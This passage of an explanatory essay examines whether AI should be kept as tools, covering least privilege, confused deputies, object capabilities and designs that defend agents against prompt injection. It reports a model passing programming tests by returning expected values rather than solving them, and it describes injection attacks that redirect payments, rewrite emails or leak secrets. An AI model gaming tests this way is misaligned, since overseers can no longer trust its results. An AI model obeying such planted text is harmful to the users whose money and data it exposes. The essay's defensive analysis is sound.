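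Armstrong is too quick to conclude that because a plan is best, the tool is motivated to carry it out. Karnofsky's tool would list the plan with its score, and the company could choose the next-best plan instead. But Armstrong describes the company's temptation well. The difference between the two scores is the value the company gives up by keeping the AI a tool, and that difference probably grows as the AI improves.

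### If agency is only a thin layer

One critic of Gwern accepts that people will build agents but denies that agency is the main source of their intelligence. Developers make a language model by first training a large network to predict a fixed body of text. The critic says that this stage used 99.9% of the computation behind a system like GPT-3.5, which powered early versions of ChatGPT, and that the later training that made it a helpful chatbot was a light addition. If so, agents would be useful products built on a model that got most of its intelligence without acting.

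The 99.9% figure describes an early chatbot. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so the layer is probably thicker now. Such training may also change the model in ways its makers don't want. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AIs become more agent-like as developers train them to be more effective. It cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. This is evidence that rewarding results can teach a model to cheat. For a similar reason, the Scientist AI's designers refuse to train it on the consequences of its answers.

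If most of the intelligence is in a predictor, keeping AI as a tool protects well against hijacking and overreach, because a tool can't send mail or delete files. People may still act on its bad advice, especially once they trust it enough to stop checking.

Limiting AI to advice gives much less protection against a user who means harm. Bengio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that somebody could use a Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or to write propaganda for particular groups of voters. In such cases the advice itself is dangerous. They also describe how a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, having a program carry out each answer, and feeding back the result. If adding agency takes little work, a ban on selling agents would not stop a determined user with access to a powerful predictor. They propose using a second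 Scientist AI to block risky questions and answers, backed by laws and regulation, but a user who controlled a private copy of the first could leave out the second.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, tried to put numbers on the choice. The report compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI can replace them and make more copies of itself. Output Y in the two worlds is:

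- Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65
- Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI workers, each of which does the work of ω people, with ω ranging from 1 to 10. N depends on how much the economy invests in computers and how many agents they can run. Research raises A, and AI speeds up research in both worlds. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while in Agent World each AI researcher does the work of 1 to 20 human ones. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from their ranges.

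| Scenario | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045 (no-AI baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI baseline | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster and ends with an economy 3.55 times the size of Tool World's. Some extreme runs pull that average up. Twenty years at the median growth rates would make Agent World's economy about 1.65 times the size of Tool World's. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

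Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. Tool World's workforce can grow only as fast as its population, so Sytsma calls Agent World's advantage unsurprising. The model's results depend most on how many agents a unit of computing power can support. That number's range spans a factor of a thousand, and the report classes it as highly speculative.

The comparison also varies the AI's competence along with its agency. Tool World has narrow, specialised systems, while Agent World has AI that at least matches people at their work. Neither includes one person supervising a hundred agents, or a very capable AI that only advises, which is what Karnofsky and the Scientist AI's designers propose. So 3.8 points a year is not an estimate of how much value would be lost by having people carry out a very capable AI's advice.

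Tool World may understate the value of even ordinary tools, because its AI directly helps only researchers. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% in a range of occupations and tasks. If every worker gained that much, output would be about 9% to 36% higher under the model's formula, whereas Tool World's output in 2045 is only 3% above the baseline.

Other assumptions favour Agent World. Its AI is safe and does what people want, displaced workers cause no disruption, and human and AI workers are perfect substitutes. The model also has no explicit limit on energy. Sytsma notes that Agent World would probably grow much more slowly if people and AI need each other's work.

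The report estimates that Tool World's omitted benefits through 2045 would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to justify choosing it. The lower figure is for planners who are most averse to risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if the danger is human extinction.

### What buyers have chosen

AI companies have mostly pursued agents. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. *Aren't AIs just tools?* lists similar announcements from Microsoft, xAI and Google, and attributes them to user demand and investor excitement. In 2026, OpenAI introduced always-on agents, and Claude Code began requesting approval less often.

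These launches show that companies expect people to want agents, but people could want agents and still manage without them. When OpenAI's agent notices a price cut on a television and starts the refund request, it saves its owner a few minutes compared with a tool that reports the price cut and says where to apply. That is only a convenience for one refund, but with fifty small matters a day, most of the advice would be worthless because the owner would never get round to acting on it.

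Letting AI act on its own is closer to necessary when an opportunity disappears before a person can read the advice, as in high-speed trading. But the same speed makes mistakes hard to stop. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, where losses mounted while people were still trying to work out what had gone wrong.

Programming falls between these cases. It doesn't strictly require an agent, because a programmer can copy a chatbot's code, run it, and paste back any errors. Over a long task, though, the programmer would spend much of the day copying and pasting. An agent that runs the tests itself removes that chore, and it doesn't need access to the company's live systems or permission to release the code.

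The television refund also shows that buyers can choose something between advice and full independence. The agent does the work but waits for its owner's approval before filing the request. Buying such a product shows that people want someone else to fill in the form, but it is weaker evidence that they want to hand over the decision.

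## Can a program's power be cut to what its task needs?

One way to make an agent safer is to limit it to giving advice. Another is to let it act but give it access only to what its current task needs. An agent that pays invoices, for example, doesn't need access to its owner's photographs. Engineers of shared computers worked out a rule for this half a century ago, and they also learned why it is hard to follow.

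### Least privilege and ambient authority

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing shared computers. One was least privilege, the rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also means that after a privilege is misused, investigators need to examine only the programs that held it.

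They give the example of an airline whose staff have different needs. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the list of everyone booked on his flights. The reservation agent doesn't need the list to do his job, so the airline loses nothing by withholding it from him.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that a system refuse access unless somebody has granted it. A program that wrongly lacks access stops working and its user soon complains, but excess access may go unnoticed because the program still works normally. This probably helps explain why programs accumulate privileges over time.

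Ordinary operating systems have never followed the rule closely. On Windows or Unix, a program traditionally runs with all the access of the person who started it, so a card game can read that person's tax returns. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this kind of access ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program wants to open a file, it supplies the file's name but no credential. The operating system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program is running under.

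Operating systems typically use an access control list to record who may use a particular file. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, which is manageable for a few hundred employees but not for programs that start and stop every second. The lists therefore name people's accounts rather than programs, so the operating system gives a card game and tax software the same access if the same person runs both. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running program separately.

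### The confused deputy

Ambient authority causes a subtler problem when a program works for two parties at once. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file to receive debugging output.
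2. Tymshare's engineers wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, in a system directory called SYSX.
3. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
4. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
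5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The licence covered the request, so the operating system agreed, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources. The customer lent it their own access to use for the debugging file, and the engineers gave it the licence to use for STAT. But a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler could not specify which authority to use. A deputy, in this sense, is a program that manages authority from more than one source, and it is confused when somebody gets it to use that authority for the wrong purpose.

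Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send it there. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. If it refused only BILL, somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare eventually let programs choose between their own authority and their user's. That solved the problem with the compiler, but other programs needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

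Hardy leaves it to the reader to show that access lists don't solve the problem. Suppose every file in SYSX has its own list. The engineers can protect the billing records by taking the compiler off BILL's list, because it never needed to write there. But the compiler has to stay on STAT's list to do its job. A customer can still name STAT as the debugging file, and the operating system will let the compiler overwrite the statistics because it is on the list. In a version from University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler's job includes updating the billing file, so it must stay on BILL's list too.

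Least privilege is therefore not enough by itself. A compiler that can write only to STAT and the customer's files has no access it doesn't need, yet a customer can still trick it into destroying the statistics. As Miller and colleagues point out, the problem is that the compiler uses legitimate access for the wrong purpose.

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities in the technical sense, which both name a file and grant access to it. The engineers give the compiler a capability for STAT, which it uses only when recording statistics. The customer supplies a capability for the debugging file, which the compiler uses for debugging output. A customer without access to BILL cannot supply a capability for it, and typing the name "BILL" doesn't give the compiler access to the file.

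### How object capabilities work

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a computer that ran many people's programs at once. Their design gave each computation a list of the objects it could use and what it could do with each, such as read but not write. A program referred to an object by its position on the list, so it couldn't refer to an object that wasn't listed.

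Saltzer and Schroeder later defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket". Miller and colleagues think comparing capabilities to tickets or keys is misleading, because a person can give a copy of a key to anybody. In what they call object-capability systems, a capability is a connection between two objects in a running system, and programs can pass new connections only along existing ones.

Suppose an assistant program needs a translation program to work on a contract. The assistant created the contract file, so it has the first capability for that file. The translator can't make its own capability by guessing the file's name, because the system keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data. The assistant has to send the translator a capability for the file, and it can do that only if it already has a capability for the translator.

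This requirement makes it possible to confine a group of programs. If no chain of connections leads from the group to the outside, its members cannot pass authority out, however closely they cooperate. They might still leak information through Lampson's covert channels.

The assistant can pass on only part of its access, such as a capability that lets the translator read the contract but not change it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states the general rule that a holder can derive a weaker capability to pass on but never a stronger one. If the translator then delegates part of the work, its helper gets read access at most.

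Withdrawing access takes a little more planning, because nobody can remove a capability the translator already holds. Miller and colleagues describe a solution from 1974. The assistant creates a forwarder, a small object that relays requests to the contract, and gives the translator a capability for the forwarder instead of the contract itself. The assistant keeps the ability to switch the forwarder off. Doing so cuts off the translator and anyone it passed the capability to, because they can reach the contract only through the forwarder. The translator keeps any text it has already read.

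Hardy reports that capability systems performed very well and were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, although he had feared that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage. He had an interest in the comparison because he worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS system used capabilities throughout. He also warned that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. This is a concern for AI agents because they mostly run on operating systems and web services built around accounts and access lists.

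### The file-open dialog

One form of this idea is familiar to anyone who has opened a document on a recent Mac. To edit a letter, a person clicks "Open" and picks the letter from a window of files. If the word processor has ambient authority, it could already have opened any of those files, and the click only determines which one it opens.

Apple's App Sandbox, which confines Mac applications, also grants access to a file when the user picks it. Apple's *App Sandbox Temporary Exception Entitlements* explains that a sandboxed application can reach its own storage, some shared locations, and places that the user shows a direct intent to use, for example through an Open or Save dialog. The operating system displays the dialog and gives the application access to whatever the user picks. A developer can limit that access to reading, according to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*.

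The person can edit the letter as before, with no extra steps, but the word processor can no longer read the tax returns in the next folder. Limiting it to one file instead of every file makes it no less useful for this job, because the person had to choose the file anyway. This is a counterexample to the idea that security always reduces convenience.

Granting access through a file dialog works less well for programs whose users don't pick files one at a time. A backup program needs the whole disk, and a search tool is little use if the user must first find the files. Apple provides exceptions for applications that need permanent access to other locations. Even with the dialog, a faulty or malicious word processor could ruin the letter the user chose.

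### Needed and excess authority

A similar approach could reduce the number of permissions an agent holds at any one time. Suppose an agent does 20 kinds of task, each of which needs 3 of 30 possible permissions, such as reading the calendar or starting a bank transfer. Its owner could grant all 30 permanently, or have the system grant only the 3 each task needs when it starts and withdraw them when it ends.

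| During any one task | Standing grant | Per-task grant |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions held | 30 | 3 |
| Permissions the task needs | 3 | 3 |
| Excess authority | 27 | 0 |
| Pairs of permissions that could be combined | 435 | 3 |

The number of pairs matters because an agent that can both read and send mail can leak what it reads. A per-task grant removes all but 3 of the 435 pairs, unless the agent carries information from one task to another. For example, an agent that reads a login code in the morning and answers invitations in the afternoon can still leak the code if it remembers it.

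If an agent does 20 kinds of task, and each needs 3 of its 30 permissions, then each permission serves two kinds of task on average. Permanently deleting one would therefore stop the agent doing about two kinds of task, while granting permissions for each task would stop none, provided the system grants the right ones. So even if a general agent needs all 30 permissions over a month, it doesn't need to hold them all at once.

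An agent can still be misused when it has only the permissions its task needs. To pay an invoice, it might need to read the invoice, look up the supplier and start a transfer. An attacker who hijacks the agent during that task can use those permissions to try to send the money elsewhere. The attacker can hide malicious instructions in the invoice itself, so that the agent reads them while it is able to make payments.

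The owner can also narrow the permissions the task needs, for example by allowing transfers only to known suppliers and only up to £500. This limits the damage the agent can do, but it could still pay the wrong supplier or pay twice. Permission for a single transfer, of the right amount to the right account, would prevent those mistakes, but someone would already have made every decision about the payment. Removing excess authority always leaves the agent with the authority its task requires.

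Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, measure an agent's excess authority by degree instead of counting permissions. They score the authority the agent uses from 0 to 1 on six dimensions, including changing data, reaching outside systems and reading secrets. The excess on each dimension is max(z − r, 0), where z is the agent's score and r is the score the task requires. If the task is only to suggest a bug fix, r for changing data is 0. An agent that edits the code and scores 0.5 has an excess of 0.5, even if its fix is correct. Using less authority than necessary on another dimension does not offset this excess.

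*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) provides measurements to compare with the 30-permission example. Its data set contains 600 requests to agents in a fictional company with six departments, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Each permission has a severity weight from 1 to 3, and an agent's exposure is the total weight of the permissions it holds, which is 31 for an agent with all 15. Limiting each agent to the permissions its department might need removed only 27.9% of this exposure. Adding a small language model that read each request and predicted the permissions it needed increased the reduction to 84.4%.

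The remaining 15.6% is about 4.8 of the 31 points. Only about half a point of that was excess, according to Noyan's separate measure of wrongly granted permissions, so nearly all the exposure left after the cut was authority that the tasks needed. The 84.4% somewhat overstates the system's success, though, because it also counts permissions that the system removed by mistake.

Fifteen permissions in an invented company may not resemble a real workload. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), agents had access to ten servers offering tools for jobs such as managing files and cloud computers, and the average request involved 3.15 of those servers. This also suggests that agents have much more access than a typical request needs, but a computer generated the requests from randomly chosen servers, so the ratio is weak evidence about what people ask agents to do.

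### Least authority for an agent's tools

An agent's owner may not know what authority a tool uses. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described only as writing text to a file. Its code also sends usage statistics over the network, which could leak private information from a company's secret project. The Brown University team wants each tool to have only the permissions needed for what the user intends, a design it calls "least authority".

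Their system first analyses a tool's code to find every effect it could have, such as writing files or using the network. But the analysis can't determine which file the tool will write to, because that depends on the request. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox that accepts limits when the tool is used, and the analysis checks that no effect bypasses its sandbox. Before each call, a program on the user's side compares the tool's possible effects with the user's policy. It then blocks the call or sends it with suitable limits, such as writing only inside the project folder.

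Adam and colleagues compared four arrangements in three programming scenarios. Each scenario had a version the user intended and a version that went wrong. In one, an agent copies a settings file into a project and later publishes the project online, which is harmless unless the file contains a secret key.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
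| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a change to a personal settings file that the user had asked for, because such changes are usually unwise, but it let the secret key go online because it allowed network access. The same action can be right in one task and wrong in another, so a fixed rule has to get one of them wrong.

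Three scenarios can't show how often the system would fail in daily use. The prototype also assumes that something else supplies the correct policy for each request. Still, the results are good evidence that once somebody has specified a precise limit, software can enforce it without blocking useful work.

Other researchers have borrowed more directly from object capabilities. When one agent delegates authority to another, *DelegateGuard* (2026) ties that authority to a holder, a purpose and a set of allowed destinations, and lets the delegating agent revoke it. It is meant to complement information-flow labels, which restrict where data can go. *Lingering Authority* (2026) is about revocable capabilities for coding agents, and *AgentCap* (2026) is about checking capabilities while an agent runs.

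An agent that reads strangers' email with its owner's authority is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) is about confused-deputy failures in the software frameworks behind agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes limiting an agent to actions that every person and program in the chain it acts for is allowed to take. This would stop a stranger from using the owner's access. But if Tymshare had applied such a rule to everything its compiler did, the compiler could not have recorded its statistics, because the customers who ran it had no access to STAT.

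Capabilities also protect less against misuse when the program holding them is an agent rather than a compiler. A compiler can be written to use one capability for statistics and another for debugging, and it will do so every time. A language model is less predictable, and prompt injection may lead it to use a legitimate capability for an attacker's purpose. Noyan concludes that an agent can't be trusted to manage its own credentials the way programs in classical capability systems do, and that something outside the agent must decide which credentials it holds.

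### Who decides what the task needs?

Someone has to name the resources an agent needs before its access can be limited to them. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that writing policies by hand is laborious and takes expertise. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that people make errors when they must translate their protection needs into a very different specification language. The file-open dialog avoids this work because people choose the file as part of the job. But people give jobs to agents largely to avoid such steps, and even a careful owner can't name in advance a resource that the agent discovers it needs halfway through.

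The available permissions may also be too broad. The Brown prototype controls network access by internet domain, but reading a social media post and publishing one can involve the same domain, in which case the prototype can only allow both or block both. Claude Cowork's list of approved domains had a similar weakness.

Requests in ordinary language make it harder to limit an agent's access to what its task needs. A user who asks an agent to "send Priya the latest contract" may know two people called Priya, and the latest contract could be the signed copy or a newer draft. A click in a file dialog identifies one file, but this request has to be interpreted before anyone can grant access. If the agent interprets the request, it is in effect choosing its own authority. A separate program could interpret it instead, but that program will sometimes grant too much access and sometimes too little.

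In Noyan's test on 100 requests, the small model withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of cases and granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld too much in 11% of cases and granted too much in 42%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be correct, averaged across permission types. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings tested.

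More capable models have similar trouble. Tu and Tu report that in the AuthBench test, frontier models withheld some access that tasks needed and granted some that was unnecessary. *FORTIS* (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a choice of "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular jobs. It did not tell them to prefer the skill with the fewest privileges. According to Tu and Tu, the models often chose skills with more privileges than necessary, more so when requests were incomplete or emphasised convenience.

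Judging a specific action may be easier than predicting every permission a task will need. *SkillScope* (2026) tests whether an action exceeds what the user's task requires. In its evaluation, it caught about 93% of the excessive actions, and about 93% of the actions it flagged were excessive. It would be useful as a second check, but because it misses about 7% of excessive actions, it can't be the only protection for something like a bank account.

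An agent doesn't always need broad permissions to carry out a vague request. For Priya's contract, the system could let the agent read the contracts folder and send one message to an address the user has written to before. The agent might still attach the wrong draft or pick the wrong Priya, but it couldn't send the contract to a stranger or touch the user's bank account. The owner could set up such limits once for each common kind of task, which is much less work than writing a policy for every request.

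This approach fails when the user's request leaves the choice of tasks to other people. Adam and colleagues give the example "read my emails and perform the TODOs". The user has named neither the tasks nor the resources, so anyone who can email the user can add a task. A system that grants whatever each task needs would do the same for a stranger's task, unless it tracks who requested each task.

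## How can an agent read untrusted text without being hijacked?

Most requests give outsiders less influence than "read my emails and perform the TODOs", because the user chooses the task and the agent reads outside material only for facts. Prompt injection is still possible, and no model resists it reliably. Some researchers therefore assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and design the surrounding software so that little harm results.

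*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a general rule for such designs, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with effects outside the agent's working memory, such as sending, deleting or paying. The agent's replies need care too, because a link in a reply can carry private data to an attacker's website. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, makes the worst-case assumption that anyone who can get text in front of the model controls everything it does next, including its use of tools.

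An agent that follows this rule can't do every kind of task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They expect better models and better attack detection to reduce the risk, but not to guarantee safety. They recommend building agents for particular applications instead, and describe six ways to do it.

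### Six designs, from strict to loose

In the strictest design, the action-selector, the model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password settings. Text in the order can't hijack the model because the model never reads it. The design rules out summarising, searching by meaning, and any task where the agent has to look at one result before taking the next step.

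In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each document and can return only a narrow answer. Suppose a user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department. For each file, a model answers yes or no to whether it is an invoice, and another part of the system emails the files marked yes. A malicious file can trick its model into answering yes, so that the file is sent to accounts, but it can't affect how the system treats any other file. The design suits sorting and filtering, but it can't be used to decide whether two contracts contradict each other, since no model reads both.

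Willison proposed the dual-LLM (large language model) design in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model might find an email address in a document and store it under a name such as $VAR. The privileged model can then request a message to $VAR, and ordinary software fills in the address. This prevents planted text from choosing a tool, but it also prevents the privileged model from changing its plan in response to what the document says.

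With code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives. The program can contain loops and conditions, and can call quarantined models to process text. The agent can therefore handle requests such as "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week", which require the program to identify the collaborators and write to each of them. The agent can't take any step the model didn't foresee when it wrote the program.

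Plan-then-execute is looser. The model fixes a list of tool calls in advance, then uses the results of earlier calls to fill in the details of later ones. An attacker can't add a call to the list, but neither can the agent, even when another call would be useful. An attacker can still do harm by influencing the details. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that plans to use only the commands for finding and moving files. A planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

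Context-minimisation deals with malicious text in the user's own request, which the other designs mostly don't address. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount, the chatbot first turns the request into a database query. The system then deletes the request, so the model doesn't see the demand for a discount when it writes its reply. The reply also can't take account of anything else the customer said.

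### Sending the boss today's schedule

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe" to illustrate two of the designs. Suppose an outsider has sent the user a calendar invitation with hidden instructions in its description. How much those instructions can do depends on the design:

| Design | How the agent does the task | What the hidden text can do |
|---|---|---|
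| Ordinary agent | Reads the calendar, then decides what to do next | Send anything the agent can reach to anyone |
| Action-selector | Runs a ready-made "email my schedule" action, if the developers included one | Appear word for word in the email |
| Plan-then-execute | Commits to reading the calendar and emailing John, then writes the email | Change the body of the email |
| Code-then-execute | Runs a program that passes the calendar to a quarantined model for formatting and emails the result to John | Change the body, using only what the quarantined model received |

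A fixed plan prevents malicious text in the calendar from changing the email's recipient, because the agent chose John's address before reading the calendar. The text could still alter the body, for example by removing a meeting or adding a request for John to approve something in the user's name.

The same gap appears whenever a plan is right but a value in it is wrong. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt-injection attacks, describes an agent that summarises an invoice for $500 and reports the total as $50. Checking the names and order of the agent's actions would not catch the error, since the agent was supposed to write a summary. Similarly, a payment the user expected can go to the wrong account.

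Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means outsiders can't change which actions run, in what order, or under what conditions. Data-flow security means they can't manipulate the values those actions use. Separating the planner from untrusted text provides control-flow integrity but not data-flow security.

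Bad values can also leak secrets. A user might ask an email assistant to reply to a message with whatever information the sender wants. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, hidden text in the message could make the assistant look up additional private information and encode it in the reply using invisible characters. The agent would still be following its plan, because the attacker is the sender it was told to answer.

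### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control addresses this by tracking where data came from and who may see it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

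When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. A summary of a trusted memo and an untrusted web page is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carol may read a budget, and Ben, Carol and Dev may read a contract, only Ben and Carol may read a text that draws on both. A model's output takes the combined label of everything the model was shown, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced the output.

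Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and any detail that has to be trustworthy, came from trusted data.
- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. If S is the set of permitted readers and R is the set of recipients, the software allows the message only when R ⊆ S.

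The permitted-flow policy limits the damage from hijacking but doesn't prevent it. A hijacked assistant could still send a misleading message to the user's colleagues, but it couldn't send the budget to a stranger. The trusted-action policy stops a stranger's email from causing the assistant to send a message, while letting the user deliberately share a confidential file with an outside lawyer.

Requiring both policies gives the strongest protection but would block the message to the lawyer. The system in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which builds on FIDES, lets a tool send data out if either policy is met. This lets users share what they like, but it would also let through the reply with secrets hidden in its text, unless the policy required the text itself to be trusted. This is because the user asked for a reply, so the decision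 to send one was trusted.

The labels also have to be right. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, though somebody may have shared it more widely. They suggest that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no planted instructions in it, but warn that relying on such judgements can weaken the guarantee. FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data, so an outsider who sees whether the agent accepted a meeting may learn something from the decision, even if the agent sends no secret text.

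### What one untrusted email does to an agent

With simple label tracking, once the planning model reads a stranger's email, its whole conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every decision it makes afterwards. The trusted-action policy then blocks all consequential actions, including those the user asked for at the start. *APPA* (2026) reports that ordinary tracking leaves the agent's later work permanently blocked, and proposes a way for agents to recover.

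*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a similar restriction works. The proof compares an agent with a hypothetical twin that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys planted instructions. The agent is secure if an attacker can't learn more about any secrets from it than from the twin. Suppose a user authorises an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who obtains the calendar through a planted instruction has gained nothing, because they could have obtained it by requesting a meeting. Obtaining a password-reset code would be a leak, because no request would make the twin reveal it.

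Dongol showed that an agent with a fixed plan meets this standard if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently revokes every tool a planted instruction could call. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers only one call, and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the user's secrets. It covers an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. If the system revokes the sending tool only after the agent has read both the email and a secret, the attacker can get the secret out first.

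An assistant that loses its sending tool when it reads an email can't answer that email. Dongol's standard doesn't measure this loss, because the imaginary twin loses the tool as well, and an agent that can do nothing at all would pass. One remedy is to restore the tools only after starting a fresh session that contains none of the untrusted text. An agent can then work through an inbox one message per session, although it still can't reply to a message using a tool it lost by reading that message.

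### Handling text without reading it

FIDES avoids most of this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, as in the dual-LLM design. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. To summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the agent takes these steps:

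1. The planner calls the tool that reads emails. The software puts their untrusted contents in a variable.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarise the variable. The summary goes into another variable.
3. The planner asks to send the second variable to the colleague, and the software inserts the text.

The planner has read nothing untrusted, so its decision to send a message and its choice of recipient are still trusted, but the message is not. One of the emails might make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, for instance, but it can't make the agent contact anybody else. A stricter policy could require the message to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't send the summary.

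Sometimes the planner needs information stored in a variable. It can open the variable, but this adds the text to the conversation and makes the conversation untrusted, with the usual consequences for later actions. The planner can limit those consequences by instead sending the quarantined model a question with a short list of possible answers. For example, it needs only a yes or no to check whether the user's latest emails include a meeting request. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, and the planner uses that variable, unopened, to create the calendar event.

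The yes or no is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit of information. FIDES records the type of each answer alongside its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no while rejecting free text from the same source. This is the same idea as Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, and it has similar weaknesses. A false yes could put a fake meeting in the calendar, and Willison doubts that even a limit of 30 characters would always keep instructions out.

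*APPA* takes a related approach, in which a disposable branch of the agent reads the untrusted data and returns an answer in a restricted format. The main conversation keeps its original label and does not take in the branch's contaminated history.

### Endorsing a document once

If a short answer isn't enough, the user can vouch for the text. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item requires a consequential action. If the agent opens the email without the user's endorsement, its conversation becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each action separately. If the user endorses the email first, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent can carry out all ten actions without asking again.

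The PRUDENTIA system gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can choose between these options. Asking for an endorsement sometimes wastes the user's time. In one test, a user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. This only required showing the user some text, so the planner opened the relevant variables without asking. Its conversation became untrusted, but this didn't matter because no consequential action followed.

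That treats replies to the user as harmless, but a planted instruction could replace the reset link with a link to a fake site. Costa and colleagues also treat replies as inconsequential by default, though they note that the software can check them against a policy where necessary.

Endorsement saves nine interruptions in the to-do example, but the user has to judge the whole email before seeing what the agent will do with it. If an attacker has hidden an eleventh item in invisible characters, endorsing the email makes that item trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the endorsement screen to future work, but suggest showing where the data came from and how it is labelled.

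### Which tasks force a choice?

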